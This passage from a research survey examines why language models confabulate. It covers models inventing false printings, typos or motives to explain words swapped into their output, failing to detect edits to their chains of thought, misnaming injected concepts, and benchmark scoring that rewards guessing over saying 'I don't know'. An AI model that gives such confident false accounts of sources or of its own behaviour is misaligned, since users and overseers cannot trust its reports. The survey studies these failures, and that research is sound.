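If there is a second Hague in Nebraska, the document and the model's memory can both be right, just as a Dublin printing of *Pride and Prejudice* would make both "lease" and "wife" genuine. When the planted answer made the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more cautiously suggested that there might be another person with the same name. This was not a confabulation, because the model presented it as a guess.

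The rest of Claude's reply did not indicate whether its conclusion was right. When it rejected the claim about Seki in another condition, it recited the same three facts: he was an astronomer, discovered a comet and taught the guitar. Jeripity Venkata found 71 pairs of replies in which a model had given opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in these pairs scored 0.784 for similarity in meaning, compared with 0.817 for pairs that agreed and 0.140 for replies to unrelated questions. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its answer.

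All eight models had a higher flagged share on obscure subjects, where Llama's reached 19.2%. This is a bad sign for how models will handle altered novels, since a model may know a famous sentence well but little about its printing history.

Still, the study differs from the Austen case in two ways. A user who says "I found a source" puts some pressure on the model to agree, which is missing when a user pastes in a sentence and asks if anything is wrong. The software also searched only replies that accepted the planted answer, while the model in the Austen example rejects "lease", restores "wife" and then makes up a history for the error. The software would therefore not have counted a reply that correctly named Trikonis and then blamed a misprinted film catalogue for the mention of Nutter, and none of the prompts asked how the wrong name got into the source.

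## What models say when their own output or internal state is altered

Some researchers change a model's answer while the model is still writing it, or add something to the model's internal activity, and then examine what the model says. Several recorded separately whether the model noticed the interference and whether it explained the interference correctly, which the studies of riddles and planted answers didn't do. These experiments are the closest laboratory parallel to the Austen example, although none used a famous book.

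### A word swapped while the model writes

Because models write one token at a time, software can swap a word in an answer before the model continues. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) used this to test 19 open-weight models. Each model answered simple factual questions, such as how many days there are in a week. Whenever it wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. The models were not warned about the swaps.

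Cetoli paired 100 questions with 100 random words. As a hint, one further set of trials used the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. Each model went through 10,100 trials in total. The software recorded the surprisal of the eight tokens after each swap, leaving out the swapped word, and compared it with an undisturbed answer to the same question:

Δs = mean surprisal after the swaps − mean surprisal in the undisturbed answer

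A jury of three language models then gave each reply any of four labels that applied:

- *flagged*, if it remarked that a word was out of place
- *corrected*, if it still gave the right answer
- *derailed*, if it became incoherent or fixated on the odd word
- *switch aware*, if it reported that one word had replaced another

| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Flagged | Corrected | Derailed | Switch aware |
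|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 48% | 76% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.16 | 45% | 38% | 83% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 14% | 32% | 82% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 12% | 97% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 28% | 82% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% | 36% | 79% | 0.0% |

Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats per token. The share of replies that flagged the odd word ranged from 1% to 46%. Across all models, fewer than one reply in a thousand reported a substitution.

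A larger rise in surprisal didn't make a model more likely to comment. Surprisal rose three times as much in gpt-oss-20B as in Qwen2.5-14B, but gpt-oss-20B flagged the odd word less than a third as often. So a model's surprisal could spike at "lease" even if the model never mentions the word. The exact size of the rises is uncertain, because Cetoli compared the tokens after each swap with the average for a whole answer. Words that follow "the" are mostly nouns and adjectives, which may be harder to predict than average even without a swap.

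#### The causes that models invented

When Qwen2.5-14B was asked how many letters are in the English alphabet, the software changed "the" to "doormat" in its answer. The model gave the right number, 26, but suggested that "doormat" was a typo by the user, who had never typed it. Gemma 3 27B noticed "scarf" in its answer and said it had been "trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

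In each of these replies, as in the Austen answer, the model identified the right word and then gave a false account of how the word got there. In the rowboat reply, it also failed to restore the word it had written, "the". The doormat reply is a borderline case of confabulation because the model said only that the word "seems to be" a typo.

Cetoli writes that replies that discuss the odd word typically offer a plausible but false explanation. The jury had no label for invented causes, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often replies contain false commentary. Readers can't work out that rate from the table either, because a reply can flag a word without explaining it.

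The near-zero rate for reporting a substitution is partly due to the design. The software replaced every "the", including those in the model's explanations, so no model could write that "lantern" had replaced "the". One reply from Qwen2.5-32B came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern". A model could still have reported the interference without naming the missing word, but almost none did. The jury also seems to have been generous, since it gave the switch-aware label to a reply that proposed a correction without reporting tampering. In that reply, Qwen2.5-72B called "Hammock" in its list of weekdays a typo and said that "Sunday" should replace it.

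Models flagged the hint, "Mandela effect", in 22% of replies, compared with 16% for the other words, but it also derailed them more often (89% against 78%). All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### Edits to stories and reasoning

A model may do better if it can look back over a finished text. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, using six leading models and 36,000 stories. One model wrote a story, a model edited part of it, and the original writer had to identify the changed part. The writers consistently did better than guessing, but accuracy varied widely between pairs of models. It fell as the stories got longer, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

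Models were worse at spotting changes to a *chain of thought*, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited half of the chains they showed to four open models, so guessing would score 50%. The models generally scored only modestly higher, often not by a statistically significant margin. Even deleting the second half of the working usually left accuracy close to chance on two of the three question sets. The models got these scores after being warned that someone might have edited their reasoning, and without the warning they did no better than chance.

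In a separate test, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of edit to look for and asked where it was. Accuracy was in the low single digits for a paraphrased or deleted step, but between 42.5% and 89.5% for an irrelevant step inserted into the working. In the poems, too, added lines were much easier to find than missing ones. The models were about as good at detecting edits to other models' reasoning as to their own. They were apparently looking for oddities in the text, as a proofreader would, rather than drawing on any special knowledge of what they had written.

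Stronger models may be less likely to disown their own text by mistake. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into Claude Opus 4.5's replies. The text argued against the model's usual preferences, such as its preference for indie games over blockbusters. When asked whether the text was its own, the model detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned a genuine reply. In 32% to 40% of trials, it either disowned the text but went along with it, or returned to its own preference without disowning the text. The second behavior is similar to a model reading "Marley was deaf" and replying that Marley is dead, without mentioning the change.

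None of these three studies scored explanations of who had made the edit or why.

### Concept injection

The text stays the same in *concept injection*, where researchers alter the model's internal activity instead. At each layer of a model, every token has a long list of numbers, called its *activation*, that the next layer works from. To find a pattern that stands for bread, researchers can record the activation when the model is about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words:

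v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

They then add this pattern to the model's activation h at a chosen layer, with strength α, while the model processes an unrelated request:

h′ = h + α · v(bread)

Finally, the researchers ask the model whether it notices anything. The prompt doesn't mention bread, so the model can't find the answer by reading it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, then tested whether they could detect an injection. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The ordinary commercial versions never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

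#### Correct reports with unverified details

When Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters into Opus 4.1, the model correctly said that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense" and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that the experiment verifies only that the model detected the injection and named the concept, and that the rest of the reply may be confabulated.

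In another trial, the model correctly detected "constellations" and added that it was thinking of Orion and the Big Dipper. The injected pattern came from the word "constellations" alone, so nothing in the experiment supports the extra detail. This detail is even harder to check than the imaginary Penhallow, because nobody can establish whether Orion was present in the model's activity.

Lindsey also injected random patterns, which have no known meaning, and reversed versions of the concept patterns. Models sometimes reported these too and named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania" with no discernible logic. He suspects the words were confabulated even when the detection was genuine.

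#### Words put in the model's mouth

In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked the models whether they had meant to say it. They typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

Next, he injected the pattern for the forced word into the model's activity while it read the sentence. Opus 4.1 apologised less often and sometimes claimed the word as its own. It also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In the "bread" example, the explanation was so strained that the model backed away from it. In another, it confidently gave a more plausible one. Injecting the pattern after the forced word didn't have this effect, which suggests that the model used its earlier activity to judge whether it had intended the word.

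Like the shoppers who chose between identical stockings, the model gave a reason for a choice that had a different cause. It kept to its explanation when a plausible one was available, so an accurate-sounding explanation may depend on what the model can find to say. With a famous novel, it could often find something plausible.

### Noticing an injection but naming the wrong thing

Lindsey's measure of success combined noticing and naming. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated them in two large open models, using 821 concepts. Neither model raised a false alarm in a few dozen control trials. Among coherent replies, the rates depended on the layer that received the injection:

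| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

Many of the other reports named a wrong concept, often "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names and 21.3% of Llama's. "Dog" was also common. Lindsey had seen a hint of this in an experimental version of Claude Opus 4, which sometimes reported injections that hadn't happened and most often named "apple" or "elephant".

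"Apple" seems to be a default answer, at least for Qwen, which gave it a probability of 97% when asked just to "Name a word". The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. Checks that look for disagreement between repeated answers could miss a wrong guess this consistent.

Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its replies, while correct ones came later, at between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, the model detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often at middle and late layers. They conclude that the model detects only that something is unusual, and then either gives a default answer or, if the injection continues for long enough, is pushed towards the right word.

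Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found an even wider gap between reporting an injected concept and naming it in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images as well as text. They showed the model a plain grey image, injected a concept, and asked what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. The model reported 61% of the injections but named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials. It had no false alarms on the control images. The same injection produced the right word more often, 8.7% of the time, when the researchers asked for the first word that came to mind and didn't mention injected thoughts.

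The closest thing to false commentary in these experiments is when a model correctly detects a change but names the wrong thought. However, the prompts encouraged this. The image study required the model to name the thought in one word, and Lederman and Mahowald asked what the thought was about. A model that accepts such a question has to supply something, as with Mendelson's question about the missing words in *The Waves*.

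### Evidence that some models do know what changed

The same image study provides the clearest exception. Gemma-3-27B reported 44.7% of injections and both reported and correctly named 34.7%, or 31.3% if only exact matches count. When asked for the first word that came to mind, it gave the exact word 3.3% of the time. If the injection simply pushed the right word into the answer, it should have done so in both cases. The model also reported an injection in three of the 972 trials that had none.

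When the image showed an unrelated object, Gemma's detection rate fell to 15.3% and its rate of correct naming to 2.7%. With a stronger injection, Gemma reported seeing the concept in the blank image about half the time. In those cases it identified the concept correctly but attributed it to the wrong source, like someone who quotes an altered line correctly but credits it to the wrong edition.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs that a smaller Qwen model could detect a concept injected into its earlier activity. They injected the concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model about it. When they asked a plain question after an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.3%. It rose to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier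 activity, while the probability without an injection stayed below 1%.

They then asked which of nine concepts they had injected, and measured how much the model's choice revealed about the true answer. A perfect choice among nine would provide

log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

and pure guessing would provide none. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, reading the choice from a layer just before the output. The model identified "programming" almost every time and never identified "cats" or "bread". Across the prompts, better detection tended to go with better naming, but two larger models showed no significant link.

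Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of the concept can remain in the model without the model recognising them. Injecting "death" may simply make "death" the most likely item on a list. The Gemma result is harder to explain this way because that experiment included a comparison with the first word that came to mind.

Noticing an injected concept and naming it appear to use different parts of a model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found largely separate mechanisms for the two in Gemma-3-27B, with naming handled in later layers. Some components respond to an injection by suppressing others that normally make the model answer "no". Weakening the model's trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model also named the right concept from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from zero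 to 7.3%. The model named the right concept in roughly 40% of its detections both before and after the change.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) makes a related distinction between "gate" components, which affect whether a model reports an intervention, and "router" components, which affect which position it reports. Because the mechanisms are separate, a correct detection doesn't show that the name that follows it is correct, though it doesn't mean that every name is a guess either.

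### Noticing, or only saying yes

An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Lindsey's. At one setting, the model appeared to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections also pushed it towards "yes" when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

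The researchers measured the push in *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and subtracted one effect from the other:

push on the injection question − push on the unrelated question = 3.19 − 3.22 = −0.03

The difference was close to zero in all 40 settings they tried, so the general push explained the whole of the apparent detection.

This doesn't refute the results from larger models. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found none in Gemma. Macar and colleagues tried adding the difference between two concept patterns, then subtracting it. If adding it worked by pushing the model towards "yes", subtracting it should push towards "no". For pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions triggered detection 23.3% of the time.

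The results for Qwen3-235B are more mixed. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias towards "yes", but some on stranger questions. At one setting, the injected model agreed in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it agreed with either claim, but at many other layers it said just as often that a different model had received one. Ferrara (2026) raises a further problem in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Researchers usually match random control patterns to the concept patterns in size, but two patterns of the same size may disrupt a model to different degrees.

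#### Finding the place

Asking a model which sentence contains an injected concept avoids the problem of a general push towards "yes", because that push doesn't favour one sentence over another. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences, their small Llama model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, but only when they injected the concept in the early layers.

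Identifying which sentence was altered may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence among nine from the activity of the open model OLMo 3 32B. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of training, the model's answers were right 89.6% of the time. The classifier also beat chance on an untrained network, with 37.2%. The location is evidently easy to read from the model's activity, so a model may be able to report it without having any other information about the change.

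A model can also carry a detectable pattern without reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and could still be read where the model formed its answer. They could train the model to name the state without error. Yet in their tests, the model reported pain no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

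### Why an altered book is a different problem

Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may only detect that something is unusual. Without changing the model's internal activity, they added a prompt telling it that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that could detect real injections often reported this as an injection too. When the researchers offered "the prompt" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell a prompt from an injection.

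A general sense that something is unusual might be enough to notice a change in a novel, since a reader can spot "lease" without examining their own mind. The models' mistake about the source is more relevant, because they blamed an injection even though the obsessive instruction was in their context. With "lease", they would have even less evidence about the source.

A model also compares different things when it checks its own output than when it checks a famous text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and describe it, but began the answer for it with "Haggis is". The model could report that someone had supplied the opening. When the researchers replaced its stored record of the question with the record of a question about haggis, the reports almost disappeared. The model had apparently compared the opening with what it had planned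 to write, whereas it can compare an altered sentence by Austen only with its memory of the wording.

G. and Lindsey also checked whether the reports depended on the part of the model's activity that tracks surprising tokens. Changing only that part did not change the answer. The result comes from one older model on one task, but it is evidence against assuming that a model whose activity registers "lease" as surprising will use that signal when asked about the sentence.

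An altered word in a book, such as "lease", is much easier for a model to identify than an injected concept, because the model can quote the word from the page, while the concept appears nowhere in the text. Failing to name an injected concept is therefore closer to failing to say where "lease" came from than to failing to find the word.

Unlike a changed book, the interference also affects the reply directly. A continuing injection can push its own concept into the explanation, and Cetoli's software kept swapping words as the model explained itself. A model discussing altered Austen text can write normally, so it should derail less often, but any false history it gives will be easier to read and perhaps easier to believe.

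Finally, some true causes are easier for a model to guess than others. Few people have a word replaced while they are writing it, so a typo or a joke is a natural explanation for "scarf". Changing a famous line to test a chatbot is fairly ordinary, so models might suggest that explanation far more often than Cetoli's models reported a substitution, but they could also blame printers, editors or critics.

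## Explanations from inside the model and from training

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model with no information about where "lease" came from often gives an answer instead of saying it doesn't know. A familiar name may suppress the usual "I don't know", or a signal that something is wrong may fade before the model answers. Training may reward guesses, and the start of a reply or the wording of a question may push the model into giving explanations it has no basis for. These causes could all operate at once. None of the studies behind them used altered literature, so applying their findings here takes some extrapolation.

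### Familiar names and "I don't know"

Much of the research on familiarity uses *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that represent a model's activation as the sum of a few patterns from a very long list. Each pattern is called a *latent*, and people can often tell what it responds to.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used them to study how Google's Gemma 2 models respond to the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then scored each latent by how well it told the two groups apart:

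separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Some latents were active almost only on known names. Others, which the researchers found by reversing the subtraction, were active almost only on unknown names. The best latents worked for all four kinds of name. The "unknown" latent was also active on altered titles of a film and a Beatles song, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine", while the "known" latent was active on the originals, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine".

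The researchers then changed the strength of these latents while chat versions of the models answered questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" latent made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer nearly every time. Removing that latent's pattern from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" latent had only a slight effect overall, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, where it had previously declined to answer. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

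In 2025, Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it had no record of him. Components that promote such replies seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, components that respond to known names and answers suppressed these default components, and the model replied "Basketball". Artificially strengthening the known-answer components made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

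The same research includes a mistake much like the Austen one. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model answered that it couldn't confidently name one. For Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Some known-name components were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. Recognising his name apparently switched off the "can't answer" reply, even though the model lacked the information to name his papers. Austen's name and her famous sentence could likewise lead the model to treat a question about printing history as answerable.

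This can't be the whole mechanism. Strengthening the components for unknown names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that did work were also far stronger than the components' natural activity.

#### Degrees of familiarity

Familiarity may also come in degrees. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, ranked by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. A simple classifier applied to each model's activity just before it answered could separate real names from invented ones in all four model families. In the two families adapted to Polish, the classifier's score also rose with popularity, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11.

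Brzezinka then pushed the activity of one model, Gemma-4-12B, towards "familiar" or "unfamiliar" while it answered questions about athletes. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent made-up biographies instead. Random pushes of the same strength produced no refusals, and at the strengths where the directed pushes worked, they only garbled the text. The test used just 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka derived the direction from those same athletes.

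The largest models from the other three families never refused in 1,600 answers each, even though their internal activity distinguished real names from invented ones. Gemma refused 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. An internal signal that a name is unfamiliar therefore seems to lead to refusal only where training has taught the model to act on it. A model that is cautious about biographies may not be cautious about printing histories.

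#### From names to passages

All of this evidence concerns names rather than passages, and the mechanism could make a model either more or less cautious about an altered novel. *20 Angry Men* counted as unknown, so an altered sentence might also look unfamiliar and make the model more cautious. But replacing "wife" with "lease" leaves most of Austen's sentence intact, along with any mention of her name, so the sentence might still look familiar. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

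If familiarity with a book causes the false commentary, a model should answer "I don't know" about the source of a planted word less often for a famous book than for an obscure one, even though it has no information about the source in either case. Removing the names of the author and characters should make such answers more frequent, provided the model can still detect that the wording is wrong.

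### A signal that fades before the answer

A model's internal activity can reflect a problem that its answer misses. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychology experiments on reading. In both versions of one story, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. In the coherent version she has never worried about her diet, and in the other she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years.

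The researchers compared several ways of telling the versions apart. They measured the probability the model assigned to the key sentence, and trained classifiers on the model's activity at the end of that sentence and at the end of the story. They also asked the model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt. The table gives the accuracy of each method.

| Model | Classifier at the key sentence | Classifier at the end of the story | Unlikelihood of the key sentence | Model's own ratings |
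|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 88.0% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 88.0% | 59.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.0% | 60.0% | 84.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% | 62.5% | 77.2% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 72.0% |

The classifier applied to the key sentence beat the model's own ratings every time. But the classifier had an advantage, because the researchers had selected that sentence for it and trained it on labelled examples, while the model had to find the contradiction by itself.

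The classifiers did worse by the end of the story. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the information may decay or may stay with the earlier sentence, where the model can still reach it through attention. The two smaller Qwen models give some support to the second explanation, since their ratings were more accurate than the classifier at the end of the story.

The signal may also reflect surprise more than contradiction. In another version of the story, Mary's friend Joan has confused her with somebody else, so Mary was never a vegetarian. The cheeseburger is still unexpected, but it no longer contradicts anything. Classifiers separated these stories from the incoherent ones with only 41% to 64% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, compared with 80% to 92% on the ordinary pairs.

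If the model's answer draws only on a vague signal that something is odd, the model may report a problem and then guess what it is, much as models that detected an injected concept often named the wrong one. One of the reasoning models found it odd that a character did extra workouts before and after his walks, though this detail was innocent.

A fading signal may therefore well explain missed changes and wrong locations. It explains much less of the Austen answer, where the model identifies the exact word and restores the right one before inventing the Dublin printing. Asking about an altered sentence immediately, instead of several pages later, should help the model find the change, but it should make little difference to how often the model invents a source for a change it has located correctly.

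The study also found that the models' activity responded more strongly to events that clashed with their setting, such as rain in the desert, than to behaviour that clashed with a character's established traits. Human reading times showed no such difference. The model result suggests that a model is more likely to notice an iPhone in *The Great Gatsby* than a line that makes Nick Carraway act out of character.

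### Rewards for guessing

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*, and then train it further to give useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages encourage false answers.

In pretraining, the difficulty is with facts that follow no pattern. A model can work out spelling rules from examples, but no rule will give it a stranger's birthday. For a simplified case, the researchers derive a rough minimum:

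rate of false answers ≳ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data

If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof treats a model that generates statements as if it also had to judge which statements are valid. It shows that the model's error rate in generating statements is at least about twice its error rate in judging them, minus two terms that are usually small.

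No rule predicts which printing of a text will contain which error, just as no rule predicts a person's birthday. A model can therefore restore a word that appears in many copies of the text, such as "wife", and still get the history of the misprint wrong. This doesn't explain why the model offers a history at all.

#### The score of a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of guessing on the way most tests award points. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and "I don't know" earns nothing:

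expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p)L

expected score of "I don't know" = 0

With no penalty, the expected score of a guess is simply p, so even a wild guess is better than admitting ignorance. With a penalty, guessing pays only if p is above a threshold t:

t = L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Score of a guess with p = 10% | Score of a guess with p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
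| 0 | above 0% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | above 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a false claim.

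Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show this effect in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

The same paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four, from 49% to 42% in GPT-5's case. But with a penalty of 1 point for errors, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that made the model more trustworthy.

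Telling the models about the penalty also helped. Without the second answer, adding the rule to the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even with the rule in the prompt, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

#### What happens when training rewards change

The SimpleQA results show what tests reward, but not that those rewards caused the guessing. Training experiments come closer to showing this. In *KARL* (2026), researchers trained models on factual questions, giving 1 point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Accuracy rose, but the models stopped abstaining altogether. Fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer led to another problem, which the researchers call "abstention collapse".

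*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B full credit both for right answers and for expressing uncertainty. The model, which had rarely abstained, then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, another set of factual questions. It abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. Under that scoring rule alone, it could have earned full marks by never answering, but it still answered nearly half the questions. Both experiments used short questions with one answer, which are much simpler than explaining a literary change.

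#### Objections to the guessing account

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate them by experiment, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out. The second paper's design compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. A model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer differs. A literary version could compare "lease" with a genuine but little-known variant, such as Hagrid's older line about Sirius's bike.

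*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the argument applies most clearly to multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that knows nothing has a 25% chance of being right. A model that makes up the name of an edition has almost no chance of being right, so it has very little to gain from guessing, even if wrong answers aren't penalized.

An increase in "I don't know" answers also doesn't prove that a model is weighing the odds. A model might abstain more after reading about a penalty, but not at the right level of confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models given explicit scoring rules, makes this distinction in its title.

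Researchers disagree more broadly about whether developers can eliminate false answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid them for every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that they aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two claims are compatible if "I don't know" doesn't count as an error.

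#### Why volunteer a history?

The guessing account fits a direct question about where "lease" came from better than it fits commentary that nobody requested. Suppose a model is 95% likely to be right about "wife", and a story about an old printing is 10% likely to be true. If a grader accepts a reply only when everything in it is true, and the two claims are independent, the expected scores are:

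"wife" alone: 0.95

"wife" and the story: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

Strict grading with no penalty would therefore discourage the story. A grader who checked only for "wife" would give 0.95 with or without the story, and so would not encourage it.

Something else must reward the extra detail, and human preference is an obvious candidate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so models learn to produce them. Every preferred Gemini's longer answers about Sherlock Holmes, and training a model on that preference would have the same effect. If this explanation is right, giving models credit for stating uncertainty should reduce invented sources without reducing the number of changes they find.

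### How one claim leads to the next

A false claim stays in the context and can lead to others, a build-up of errors that researchers call *snowballing*. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured it in long factual answers from open models by comparing what followed unsupported claims with what followed supported ones:

relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

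Larger Qwen3 models were less likely to make an unsupported claim after a supported one, but an unsupported claim raised the risk of another by a larger factor. From the smallest model to the 8B version, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%, while the relative risk after an unsupported claim rose from 1.08 to 1.71. For the 8B model, this implies a chance of about 50% after an unsupported claim.

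Errors might also cluster because some parts of a subject are harder than others. Chakrabarti compared only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which only partly rules this out. A further experiment provides better evidence of cause. It used a stronger model to adjust next-word probabilities wherever the two models disagreed sharply, while keeping their average disagreement fixed. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%.

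The model's uncertainty about its next token jumped when a false claim began, then fell by half within one token. This may be why invented details such as the Dublin printing read smoothly.

The paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable goes too far. On one test, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsupported claims started at 11% and rose by about 153% by the end of an answer, while the smallest model's rate started at 63% and rose by 14%. These increases imply final rates of about 28% and 72%, so the larger model was still much more accurate.

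#### Does a correct opening cause trouble?

The Austen answer opens with a true statement, and in Chakrabarti's data a true claim makes the next one more likely to be true. Snowballing therefore explains the step from the Dublin printing to the critic Penhallow better than it explains the step from "wife" to the Dublin printing.

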